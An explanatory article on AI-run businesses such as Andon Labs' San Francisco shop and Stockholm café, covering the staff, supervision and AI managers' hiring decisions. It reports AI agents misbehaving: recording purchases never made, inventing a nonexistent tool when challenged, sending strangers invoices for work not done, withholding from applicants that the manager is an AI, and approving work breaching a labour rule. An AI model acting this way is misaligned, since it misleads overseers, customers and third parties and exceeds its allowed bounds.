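# People Who Work for AI-Run Businesses: Jobs, Supervision and Accountability

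## What is an AI-run business?

An AI-run business is one in which an AI agent makes the daily operating decisions, such as what to stock, what to charge and whom to hire, while a company or a person legally owns it. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that has been given tools and a goal so that it can act over many steps instead of answering one question at a time. The best-known early examples were vending machines in the offices of technology companies in 2025. A gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm followed in April 2026, both with human staff who take their daily instructions from an AI agent. A small company called Andon Labs set up all of these businesses. Neither the shop nor the café has made a profit.

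### How an AI agent runs a shop

A language model on its own turns text into more text. To have it run a shop, engineers put it inside an ordinary program, usually called a harness, that repeats a short cycle. The program sends the model text containing the goal, a list of the available tools, and whatever has come in since last time, such as a customer's message, a supplier's reply or the bank balance. The model replies with an action, such as an email ordering forty rolls from a bakery. The program sends the email, adds the result to the text, and passes everything back to the model for the next action. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview with Andon Labs' two founders, Axel Backlund described the company's test harness as a running loop with a set of tools, which the company keeps simple so that the results reflect the model and not clever engineering around it.

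The AI agent can do only what its tools allow. Luna, the AI manager of the San Francisco shop, has security cameras, email, a phone line and a company bank card, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Mona, the AI manager of the café, messages the baristas on Slack, a workplace chat service, according to the Associated Press's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026). People do the rest, which in a café is a lot of the work. "There's no API for a coffee maker," the other founder, Lukas Petersson, joked at a Fortune conference in June 2026, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). An API is a connection through which one program controls another. At the larger sites, several AI agents split the work, according to the same article. A lead agent acts as chief executive,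 and subordinate agents handle purchasing, customers' messages and logistics.

The model itself keeps no memory between cycles, so it can take into account only what is in the text that the program sends. That text has a maximum length, called the context window. A busy shop eventually fills the window, and some of the text then has to be left out. In the first version of Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, the oldest messages were dropped first. Once the record of Monday's order has been dropped, the AI agent has no record of it on Thursday unless it looks the order up.

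Hanna Petersson, of Andon Labs' technical staff, gave Brooks this explanation for the café's purchases, which included 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny room. On other days Mona missed the bakeries' deadlines, and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Forgetting is a reasonable explanation for duplicate orders, but it probably doesn't explain all of Mona's mistakes. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, according to the company post that Willison (2026) quoted. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would likely explode. This looks more like poor judgement about a physical room than forgetting.

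Rules can disappear in the same way as orders. A policy that an AI agent wrote in its first week has an effect only as long as the program keeps supplying it to the model. The Next Web reported that in August 2026 Luna needed a reminder of its own rules before it dismissed an employee. It is unclear whether the rules had left the context window or were still there and Luna failed to apply them.

The usual remedy is to let the AI agent write notes and read them back later. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes such a system, and also describes AI agents giving customers false information about their orders all the same, sometimes because they had not used a tool to check. Notes only help if they are true. Before the Fortune conference at which Petersson spoke, an Andon Labs AI agent named Vendo took dozens of simultaneous requests from journalists. It lost track of several orders, noted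 that it had bought things when it had not, and then ordered everything the night before the event. (The goods arrived in time, barely.)

Information that stays in a model's context window can also cause problems. In an early Vending-Bench run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that it was shutting the business down, but the simulation had no shutdown option and kept charging a daily fee of $2. As the charges continued, the model reported a cybercrime to the FBI, and when it got no reply, it wrote again in capitals. Newer models seem to break down like this much less often.

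### Advice, management and running the whole business

Many firms use software to help manage people without being AI-run. If a scheduling program proposes a rota and a human manager accepts or changes it, the program only advises. An AI manager hires, schedules, instructs or assesses workers itself, and it can do this inside a firm that people otherwise run. The restaurant chain Chipotle comes close to having one, with a hiring bot called Ava Cado that cut its hiring process from 12 days to 4, according to Fortune's coverage of the same conference. Chipotle is still not an AI-run business, because people choose the menu, the prices and the sites.

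The shop and the café count as AI-run because Luna and Mona not only manage staff but also choose the stock, deal with suppliers and spend the money. Lukas Petersson told USA Today that Luna had "full autonomy" apart from the lease, which the company had to sign. But Moneywise, which repeats his remark, adds that Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant purchases. "AI-run" therefore means that an AI makes the routine decisions, whether or not it has the final say.

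The operator is the company or person that deploys the AI agent, funds it and can overrule it. The legal employer is the party to the employment contract that owes the worker wages and legal duties. At Andon Market, Andon Labs is both. Luna acts like a boss but is neither, because software is not a legal person and can't be a party to a contract.

The operator and the legal employer could easily be different parties. In September 2026 Andon Labs opened Pion, the platform behind its own sites, to outsiders on a waiting list, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's announcement. If a café owner used Pion to put an AI agent in charge and hired baristas through a staffing agency, the owner would be the operator, but the agency might well be the legal employer.

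An employee works under an employer's direction for a wage, and in most countries the law adds protections such as minimum pay and rules on dismissal. A contractor runs a separate business and sells a service or finished piece of work for an agreed price, usually with far fewer of those protections. Luna has dealt with both. It picked the shop's attendants, who became employees of Andon Labs, and it commissioned a muralist to paint the shop's logo, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Painting a mural on commission is typical contractor's work.

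### The vending machines, 2025

Petersson and Backlund, who went to the same high school in Sweden, founded Andon Labs in 2023. At first they tested AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was an early customer. They published Vending-Bench in February 2025, choosing a vending machine because they considered it about the simplest business there is. In the current version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent runs a simulated machine for a simulated year, dealing with difficult suppliers and paying daily fees. A run takes many millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write and that developers charge by. Andon Labs says that in May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline.

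Real customers turned out to be harder to serve than simulated ones. Andon Labs persuaded Anthropic to let it put a small fridge in Anthropic's office, and the two companies ran it as a shop called Project Vend. Anthropic explained in its 2025 report on the project that running an office shop is so straightforward that failing at it would be informative. The AI agent, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius, was good at finding suppliers, and quickly found two sellers of Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, when someone asked for it. An employee's joke request for a tungsten cube led to a run of orders for what Claudius called "specialty metal items". But Claudius also gave stock away, turned down good deals and at one point hallucinated that it had a body. Anthropic thought there were clear ways to improve on most of these failures with a better set-up and better models.

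By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Its *Safety Report* gives total sales of more than $14,000 to over 500 users. Six different models had run the machines, and the AI agents decided what to stock, what to charge and where to buy. Andon Labs restocked the machines for a fee when an AI agent sent a request. The company concluded that none of its AI agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened.

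In one episode in the report, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" and sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for a thousand of these, and the agent granted $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. It also accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. After someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent calculated costs of about $493,345 against revenue of $40, asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. Andon Labs attributes much of this to training. Developers train these models to be helpful to whoever is talking to them, which is a problem when the models run a shop and customers want discounts.

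The company says that performance then improved. According to technews's summary of its September 2026 announcement, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025, and Petersson told Fortune in June 2026 that he doubted humans could do much better. These claims are hard to reconcile with what happened to the machine that Andon Labs helped install at the Wall Street Journal, which made the news in December 2025. Reporters there talked the AI agent into giving away its entire inventory, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls, and the machine went bankrupt. Perhaps both accounts are right, and the machines made money only where customers weren't trying very hard to get goods for free.

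### Andon Market, San Francisco

Andon Market is a shop at Union and Webster streets in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. SFist (2026) reported that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna a corporate credit card and told it to open a shop, spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Luna chose the concept, the stock and the prices. The shop sells candles, prints, games, branded merchandise and books, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of AI. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) described a boutique like any other, with "mediocre home decor" and a human attendant who greeted customers and restocked the shelves.

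The shop opened in the first half of April 2026, but accounts differ on the day. Pirate Wires, which interviewed a part-time employee who had worked there from the start, gives April 1. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, a local television report from late April, puts the opening less than two weeks earlier. Andon Labs published its launch post on April 9, and by April 14 SFist had described an opening day for which Luna forgot to schedule any staff. A quiet opening on April 1 and a public one about ten days later would reconcile most of these accounts, but that is a guess.

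It is also unclear which model was used. SFist named Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April. In its September announcement, Andon Labs said the shop and the café get noticeably better each time the models do, which suggests that the company has switched to newer models since the launch. If so, different models operating under one name may have been responsible for the scheduling blunder in April and the dismissal in August.

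The shop is losing money, though how much is unclear. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders correctly told KTVU was unlikely. In August The Next Web reported that the shop had made sales but no profit. SFGate, a local news site, visited in September and, according to Slashdot's summary, found that the shop had no customers, sold nothing useful and was losing money fast. Andon Labs agrees that the shop is losing money and attributes the loss to high rent and the cost of human staff.

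### Andon Café, Stockholm

The café opened in mid-April 2026 in the Vasastan neighbourhood. It used a model from a different developer, Google's Gemini, and had a much smaller budget of just over $21,000. Hanna Petersson told Brooks that the instructions were to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details alone, and ask for new tools if necessary. Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for baristas on LinkedIn and Indeed, and opened accounts with wholesalers. Customers can ask Mona questions over a telephone in the café.

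Brooks reported that by May 11 the café had taken in more than $5,700, but less than $5,000 of its original budget was left. Much of the rest had gone on one-off set-up costs, so the low balance was not yet a bad sign. PYMNTS based the cheerful headline of *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) on the café's first two weeks.

By November business was no longer booming. On most days the café records fewer than ten purchases, and on many days the bill for Mona's tokens matches or exceeds the takings, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*. In the spring, sales of $5,700 in about four weeks came to around $200 a day. Ten purchases would have to average $20 each to match that, which seems like a lot for coffee and a sandwich, so trade has very probably fallen since then. The café's main problem is a lack of customers,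 since a token bill that only matches the price of ten coffees is likely still well below a day's pay for a human manager in Stockholm.

### Limits of the evidence

One shop and one café are a very small sample, and nobody has given a human manager the same lease, budget and instruction to think of something to sell. Many new shops run by people also lose money in their first year, and the founders said in April that they did not expect Andon Market to be lucrative. The losses show that Luna and Mona have not overcome high rents and low sales, but it is unclear how much better or worse a person would have done.

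The customers are unusual too. Many come to the café because an AI runs it, and Brooks found them amused by the idea. *Superintelligence* on the shelf presumably appeals to the same people. In *On Running a Real Business*, posted on the shop's own site 13 days after the opening, Luna acknowledged that novelty brings people in once but won't sustain a three-year lease. At the vending machines, staff at AI companies tried to trick the AI agents instead, often several times a day at each site. Andon Labs accepted the loss of realism because it wanted the free safety testing.

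The operator, Andon Labs, also benefits from publicity. It earns its money mainly by testing models for AI developers before release, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, and a shop that makes headlines is good advertising for that work. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing, and admits that reporting on it helps the company. Andon Labs has nonetheless published many of its failures, and those failures, such as exploding eggs, attract at least as much attention as a balanced budget would.

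Claims about how little people intervene call for more suspicion. In *Andon Labs*, its page in the company directory of the start-up investor Y Combinator, the company advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop", and Petersson told Fortune that the businesses run without a single human decision-maker. But people approve Luna's larger purchases. In 2025 people also reviewed the vending AI agents' emails and stopped at least one, a snack machine agent's enquiry to MIT about licensing algorithms.

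An AI agent's own account is even weaker evidence. The *Safety Report* reproduces a conversation in which an AI agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, though no such tool existed. When Backlund challenged it, the agent gave the tool's name and a list of its inputs. Luna's statement in its post that revenue was growing deserves the same caution until somebody checks it against the till records. Reporters have visited both sites and talked to the staff, so the shop, the café and the workers are certainly real, but the sales and budget figures presumably come from Andon Labs, which keeps the books.

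Evidence from outside the company is scarce and unflattering. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs, a separate group, gave each of seven leading models $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had earned any revenue. Almost every AI agent had chosen to sleep for most of that time, and one, running on the model Qwen 3.8, had sent strangers invoices worth more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. The group spent about $2,800 on model fees and $360 on real transactions.

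Older models are at most part of the explanation for results like these. In December 2026 Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reported on 15 online businesses that three of the strongest public models had devised and run. All 15 lost money. Together they made 12 sales and lost $2,742. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and 77 hours, with no human help. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, mainly because it spent so little. Three days is too short to judge any business, and none of these had employees on a shop floor. The direct evidence on what happens when an AI agent manages staff still comes mostly from the shop and the café.

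## Which jobs do AI-run businesses give to people?

Most of the work that Luna and Mona give to people is physical, such as painting walls, carrying boxes and making coffee. People also sign the lease, because software can't, and watch the door. They point out mistakes that an AI agent can't see from a chat window, and people at Andon Labs approve the bigger decisions. One person often does several of these jobs in a single shift.

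### Bodily work

Andon Labs said in its launch post, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, that Luna hired people because it has no body and "general-purpose robotics isn't quite there yet". Luna used what Andon Labs calls gig workers to build the shop and employees to run it. It found painters on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them when they had finished. A contractor built the furniture and set up the shelves. Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, which The Next Web attributes to an alphabetical menu of locations.

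Once the shop was ready, it needed people to unlock it and stock the shelves. Three people were doing this in April, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report. Felix Johnson, a longtime retail worker, earned $24 an hour without health benefits, and two women earned $22. Luna told the reporter that Johnson had more experience. Andon Labs describes the wages as fair. Lichtenberg counted two full-time workers in June, so the third may have been part-time.

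At the café, baristas make the drinks and sandwiches. They also do the small physical jobs that a human manager would do without thinking. Mona once booked a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The driver had no key or door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. A human manager could have made the same booking, but would have had to let the driver in.

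The vending machines that AI agents ran in 2025 had no staff of their own. Andon Labs' staff restocked them for a fee, so the agents' accounts included the cost of this work. Andon Labs' staff also paid customers' refunds by hand.

### Legal-capacity tasks

A legal-capacity task is an act that only a legally recognised person can perform, such as signing a lease. A company legally counts as a person, but a human being normally signs for it. Andon Labs' founders signed the San Francisco lease at $7,500 a month for three years, according to The Star. The lease commits their company to $270,000 in rent, nearly three times the $100,000 that the founders gave Luna to spend.

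It is unclear who filled in the forms for the bank account behind Luna's card, but the account can't belong to Luna. The same is true of the payment and payroll services Luna listed in Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*. In that interview, Luna introduced itself as the shop's owner, but a few questions later it correctly said that Andon Labs Inc. owned the shop.

Luna interviewed candidates and offered them jobs, but the employment contracts are with Andon Labs, regardless of who clicks to sign them. In Stockholm, Andon Labs signed the café's lease, according to PYMNTS. However, *When Your Boss Is a Bot*, an article on the minor news site The Northern Voices, reports that the café's website names Vectorview AB, a Swedish limited company, as the operating company. The baristas' contracts are presumably with Vectorview, though none of the reporters who visited seems to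 have asked.

An AI agent can still do much of the paperwork around these acts. Mona handled the forms for the café's utilities and permits, although the company owes the money and holds the permits. Which forms Mona could submit seems to have depended partly on whether the online service required BankID, the electronic identification that Swedes use to prove who they are. Mona could apply to the police for outdoor seating because their service did not require it, according to a company post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). A person has to log in to services that do require BankID, even to submit a simple form.

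Luna had a harder time with officials. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* quotes Lukas Petersson as saying that it sometimes struggled with permits and other legal matters. Luna also wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that it could not open an account on the discussion site Hacker News, even with permission. In practice, somebody at Andon Labs has to open the account, though no law reserves that task for people.

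### Presence and trust

Luna can watch the shop through security cameras, but it can't physically block a shoplifter. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum, in a passage reproduced on Slashdot, that he sometimes ignores Luna's requests to check something in the back because he would have to leave the sales floor unattended. He is probably right, and Andon Labs pays him partly for his judgement about when to disobey.

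Customers also seem to like having someone to talk to. In its blog post, Luna credited Johnson and a colleague named Kaia with "warmth in the space that I can't replicate through a kiosk screen". This is weak evidence, since a model trained to be agreeable would probably write something similar about any colleague. Johnson said working there was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist.

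Johnson doesn't run the till. The founders told the New York Times that they left out price tags so that customers would have to talk to Luna. Customers pick up a telephone receiver and tell Luna what they want, and Luna sets up the payment on an iPad. When an SFGate reporter tried to buy an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. Johnson was standing there and could have sold the can in seconds, but he wasn't allowed to. Andon Labs gave Luna this job because it wanted to see an AI agent do it, even though a person was available and better at it. The jobs given to people at Andon Market are therefore only a partial guide to what software can't do.

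### Mistakes that people on the spot notice

Mona's order of 120 eggs is the best-known case. The order may have looked normal to Mona, since cafés buy eggs and wholesalers sell them. It took people who worked in the kitchen to see the problem, and they had to correct Mona twice. No job advertisement would list this work, but it kept eggs from exploding, though the café was still left with too many.

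Mona needed other corrections too. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona bought canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The company put the amount at 22.5 kg, while the barista Kajetan Grzelczak put it at 15 kg in *Would you take orders from a chatbot?* (Farrant, 2026). Grzelczak displayed the cans on a "wall of shame" that he made for Mona "as a present". He also persuaded Mona to stop having the sandwiches made in advance, because they went bad before anyone bought them.

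Workers have to correct some mistakes repeatedly. In photographs of the San Francisco shop, Luna keeps mistaking a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking the clerk to remove it. A human manager would presumably have resolved this by looking at the cover in person once.

People outside the business also do some of this work. Mona's application for outdoor seating included a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. After ordering mistakes, Mona often sent suppliers several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY". Willison objects that these people never agreed to take part in an experiment, and thinks a person at the operator should check any outgoing action that affects others. These checks would take up some staff time at Andon Labs, which seems fairer than taking up the Stockholm police's time.

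### Approvals and repairs

Andon Labs' staff supervise Luna. Luna told Sherwood News that Leah Stamm handles finances and some approvals, that two colleagues look after the systems, and that large purchases, new opening hours and policy changes need approval from the company's "board". An AI agent's account of its own supervision is weak evidence on its own, but this one is consistent with what Moneywise reported about approvals of significant purchases. When Luna recommended the dismissal in August, people at the company likewise reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

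Supervisors guide Luna as well as restrain it, roughly as an area manager does with a new shop manager. By Luna's account, Stamm complained early on that it was deferring too many decisions and told it to do the analysis and decide for itself. Stamm also questioned a standing order for bottled water, which Luna then replaced with free tap water.

When a tool breaks, people have to fix it. Luna reported a faulty checkout tool to the board because it could not work around the problem. At the café, a woman from Andon Labs who lives nearby looks after the cash register and the technical side, though Grzelczak said she rarely comes in. None of these accounts gives the hours involved, so it is hard to tell how much of a manager's time Luna and Mona save and how much work they just move to head office.

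### Waymo's human helpers

People set the strategy and prices of the robotaxi company Waymo, so it is not an AI-run business, but its cars drive themselves and leave some similar jobs to people, on a much larger scale. In February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars for each assistant, or 34 rides for each hour an assistant works. Filling 70 posts around the clock would take roughly 300 people on 40-hour weeks, so many more than 70 people probably have this job.

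The assistants advise the cars but don't drive them. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, which the system passes to a free assistant with the right certification. The assistant replies within seconds, for instance by suggesting a path round an obstacle or checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty. The car can reject the suggestion. In its letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo says that the car usually resolves the problem itself before the assistant answers. Waymo also has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has never used the tool outside training.

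About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where the company oversees them through outside vendors. A team based entirely in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, also has assistants who do a similar job. They are all employees in Texas and Pennsylvania, work 12-hour shifts and can receive company shares, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The technology evidently doesn't determine whether companies employ these workers directly or use vendors overseas.

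All these details come from the companies. Seven of them answered Senator Markey's questions, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), but Markey's office (2026) complained of "a stunning lack of transparency". The complaint is clearly fair on one point, because neither Waymo nor Aurora would say how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo called the number immaterial because most requests resolve themselves, but it could have published the number of requests that people answer. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how busy the 70 assistants are.

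Waymo also needs people for physical work. Its cars can't leave if the last passenger has left a door open, so in Atlanta the company began paying drivers for DoorDash, a food delivery service, to close it. Waymo and DoorDash confirmed the pilot in a joint statement to 404 Media (*Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors on Self Driving Cars*). One driver posted an offer they had received of $6.25, plus $5 after proof that the door was shut, according to Engadget's *DoorDashers are getting paid to close Waymo's self-driving car doors*. Fortune (2026) reported payments of up to $24 per door. The job may not last, since the companies expect future cars to have automated doors, according to Euronews (2026).

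A remote assistant in the Philippines can help a car in Phoenix and then one in Atlanta a minute later, but whoever shuts a car's door has to be nearby. Most of the jobs at the shop and the café also have to be done on site. Andon Labs could have Leah Stamm work for many shops, but every café would need its own barista.

### Terms of work

A person who does a physical job for an AI-run business may be an employee, a contractor, a tasker or one of the operator's own staff. A tasker is paid for a single task, usually through an online marketplace, and isn't an employee. Waymo's door-closers are the closest example of taskers here, although Waymo isn't AI-run. The table describes how each arrangement worked in the cases above, and contracts elsewhere could differ.

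| Arrangement | Who gives instructions | Who pays | Who bears the risk of idle time | Can the worker refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee (shop clerks, baristas) | The AI manager day to day; the operator can overrule it | The legal employer, by the hour | The legal employer | Small requests, in practice; repeated refusal could cost the job |
| Contractor (painters, shelf builder) | The AI agent says what it wants; the contractor largely decides how to do it | The operator's money, which the AI agent pays out on completion | The contractor, between jobs | Yes, before agreeing; afterwards the contract binds both sides |
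| Tasker (DoorDash drivers who shut car doors) | The app, after an alert about the car | The driver is paid through DoorDash; the companies won't say who funds it | The tasker | Yes, reportedly without a penalty |
| Operator's own staff (Andon Labs) | The AI agent sends requests; the company decides | The operator, which charged the vending businesses a fee for restocking | The operator | Yes, and they can overrule the AI agent |

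The evidence for the entries on taskers is thin. Briefly's *Waymo is giving DoorDash drivers money to help shut the doors*, an aggregator's summary, says that declining a door-closing job doesn't lower a driver's acceptance rate, the share of offers the driver takes. Another aggregator, Particle.news' *Waymo Taps DoorDash Drivers to Shut Robotaxi Doors in Atlanta Pilot*, reports that the companies declined to say who funds the payments.

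Whether workers are paid for idle time matters a lot in a shop with few customers. When the IEEE Spectrum reporter spoke to the clerk about an hour into his shift, two people had come in, and both had left with free pins and stickers without buying anything. Andon Labs still paid him for that hour and bore the loss. At Johnson's rate of $24, an hour's wage is nearly the $28 that Luna charges for a mug. A tasker in the same position would have earned nothing. The driver in Atlanta could make $11.25 for a few minutes' work, but only if a passenger had left a door open nearby, and nobody pays for the wait. AI agents that hire taskers through marketplaces also benefit from not having to pay for idle time.

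An operator that wanted to reduce its losses could therefore replace clerks with taskers, at least for restocking. This would be harder for theft prevention, because someone has to be present even though nothing happens most of the time.

### When a role is missing

In April the shop closed for three days because Luna had mismanaged the staff schedule. The shop had stock, money and a working AI agent, but nobody to open the door. Andon Labs says its employees have guaranteed pay, so the company presumably paid them for those days, though the reports don't confirm it.

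Something similar happened at one of the vending businesses in 2025, when customers were asking for refunds and Andon Labs' staff didn't respond for a while. The lead AI agent couldn't pay the refunds or find anyone else to do it. It recorded an "EMPIRE NUCLEAR PAYMENT APOCALYPSE CRISIS", noted more than 30 minutes without a response, and generated many notes and tasks that Andon Labs calls practically meaningless. A human shop assistant whose manager was away would probably have asked the customers to come back later.

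In June 2026, John Torous and Jill Noorily, from the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, tried to buy two mugs at Andon Market while Luna, the shop's AI agent, was offline. An employee was there with the mugs but had no authority to accept cash, a card or a payment by app. According to The Next Web, the pair then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with the shop, during which payment links failed, instructions contradicted each other and Luna sometimes didn't reply. The mugs were broken when they arrived.

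The employee was physically in the shop, as Luna can't be, and could certainly have worked a card reader, but didn't have permission to take payment. In an ordinary shop, a clerk can take money while the manager is away, and an outage at head office needn't stop a sale. Andon Labs could get most of the same protection against outages with a price list and a rule that staff may take payment whenever Luna is offline. It may have added such a rule since, but when the SFGate reporter visited in September, Johnson still couldn't sell a can of soda while Luna was working.

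## How do AI managers hire and manage staff?

The AI agents Luna and Mona advertised for clerks and baristas at Andon Labs' two sites, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire. They have since set the shifts, answered requests for leave and sent instructions by message. They have been generous bosses, but they have also lost rotas, forgotten holidays and failed to enforce their own rules.

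Most of the figures on leave, lateness and hiring come from a long write-up that Andon Labs published about its AI managers in August 2026. *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), summarises it in detail. The figures are the company's own, but what the workers have told reporters is mostly consistent with them.

### Advertising and interviews

Luna posted its vacancies on the job site Indeed, interviewed people by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web. Mona seems to have been more thorough. Kajetan Grzelczak, the barista behind the café's wall of shame, had a 30-minute interview, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*. He initially thought the advertisement was a joke because it appeared on 1 April.

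A fifteen-minute interview is short, though perhaps not very unusual for a shop job. It matters more that Luna had only a résumé and a phone conversation to judge by. A human shop owner would normally meet an applicant, and might ask for a trial shift, before offering a job. A fluent talker does well on paper and on the phone, but an employer can't learn much from either about whether somebody will turn up on time.

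Luna turned down some computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. This seems reasonable, since the students were presumably more interested in Luna than in the job, and a human manager might well have rejected them too. Luna was less willing to refuse its employees, and later agreed to nearly everything they asked for.

Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse people and "deter good applicants before they even read the role". This makes some sense as a recruiting tactic, but if Luna was right that good applicants would stay away, the information mattered to them and they would have wanted it before they spent time applying.

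A much larger study suggests that most applicants don't mind an AI interviewer. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with a recruitment firm hiring for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human recruiter, an AI that interviewed them by voice, or a choice between the two. The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% picked the AI.

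The study supports only part of what Luna does. Human recruiters read or listened to every interview and made every hiring decision, so the study shows that an AI can be good at asking questions but gives little evidence about whether it is good at choosing people. The applicants were also going to work for human bosses. Someone happy to talk to an AI for half an hour might still not want to report to one for a year, so Luna may have been right about the deterrent effect.

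### The applicant with fifteen jobs

After the shop dismissed a clerk in the summer, Luna considered a replacement who had missed the first interview and whose résumé listed more than 15 previous jobs in a single block of text. Luna still favoured hiring this person, and Andon Labs' staff had to argue with it repeatedly before the shop turned the applicant down. Fortune (2026) reported that the café's lead AI agent had handled the whole hiring process, from the listings to the offers, "all autonomously", but in San Francisco, at least, people were watching and stepped in when they disagreed.

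Andon Labs replayed the saved situation 21 times with other AI models. The models recommended hiring in all 21 runs, and in 15 they took the messy résumé as a sign of long experience.

A replay like this works because a language model's decision depends only on the text it receives, plus some randomness in its word choice. If engineers have kept the text, they can send it again, to the same model or a different one, and see whether the decision changes. This can't be done with a human manager, who would remember the first time, so replay is one of the few clear advantages of AI managers for studying how managers decide.

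The result does show that Luna's choice wasn't a fluke. If the models rejected this applicant one time in seven, 21 recommendations in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so the true rejection rate is probably lower than one in seven. This calculation treats the runs as independent, which they aren't quite, since several presumably used the same model. The saved text may also have included Luna's own favourable remarks about the applicant, which would likely lead a model reading them to favour the applicant too.

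It is much less clear that the recommendation was wrong. Nobody knows how the applicant would have done in the job, and plenty of good shop workers write bad résumés. The missed interview seems more worrying, given why the vacancy existed. Andon Labs doesn't appear to have given the same file to human recruiters, some of whom might also have recommended hiring the applicant. It would also help to change one detail at a time. If the models still recommended hiring after a second and third missed interview, that would be good evidence that they ignore warning signs. An even better test would make them choose between this applicant and a dull but punctual one, because a shop with one vacancy can hire only one person.

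### Leave, pay and a month without a day off

Luna and Mona together received 26 requests for leave and approved them all. In one case, a clerk in San Francisco wanted the next day off to attend a friend's graduation. Luna asked the other employees to cover the shift, but nobody could. The clerk decided to come in after all, but Luna insisted that the clerk go to the graduation, and the shop stayed closed for the day. This leniency does not match the title of The Star's article about Luna, *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

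Closing for a day may not have cost much, since the shop has few customers, and the graduation presumably meant a lot to the clerk. A kind human owner might have made the same choice. But there is no sign that Luna weighed the lost sales against what the day meant to the clerk, and an AI manager that approves every request has not shown that it can tell which ones would cost the business a lot.

Mona was also generous with pay. In one interview, it offered a barista a higher wage than they had asked for. Some baristas emailed before their first day to ask for a bit more, and Mona agreed. Luna offered to lend an employee money, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*.

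The approvals were less useful to the café's staff than one might assume from the count of 26. Grzelczak complained that Mona didn't remember his holiday requests. A worker whose boss grants leave and then forgets about it has to ask again, or finds out from the rota that they are scheduled to work. The baristas might have preferred a manager who refused a few requests but kept track of the leave it granted.

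In a more serious case, an employee who was saving for a car asked Luna to let them work every day in May. Luna asked a few questions and agreed, which broke a local rule on working more than seven days in a row. Andon Labs' staff reversed the approval. The employee had asked for the extra hours, but people who need money sometimes agree to work more than is good for them, which is one reason for having limits that neither side can waive.

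Andon Labs replayed this case too, again with 21 runs on various models. The models refused the request in about two thirds of the runs because of the risk that the employee would be exhausted, and the law apparently had little to do with it. That is a decent reason, but an employee who said they felt fine and had done this before might persuade the model to agree, even though the legal limit would still apply.

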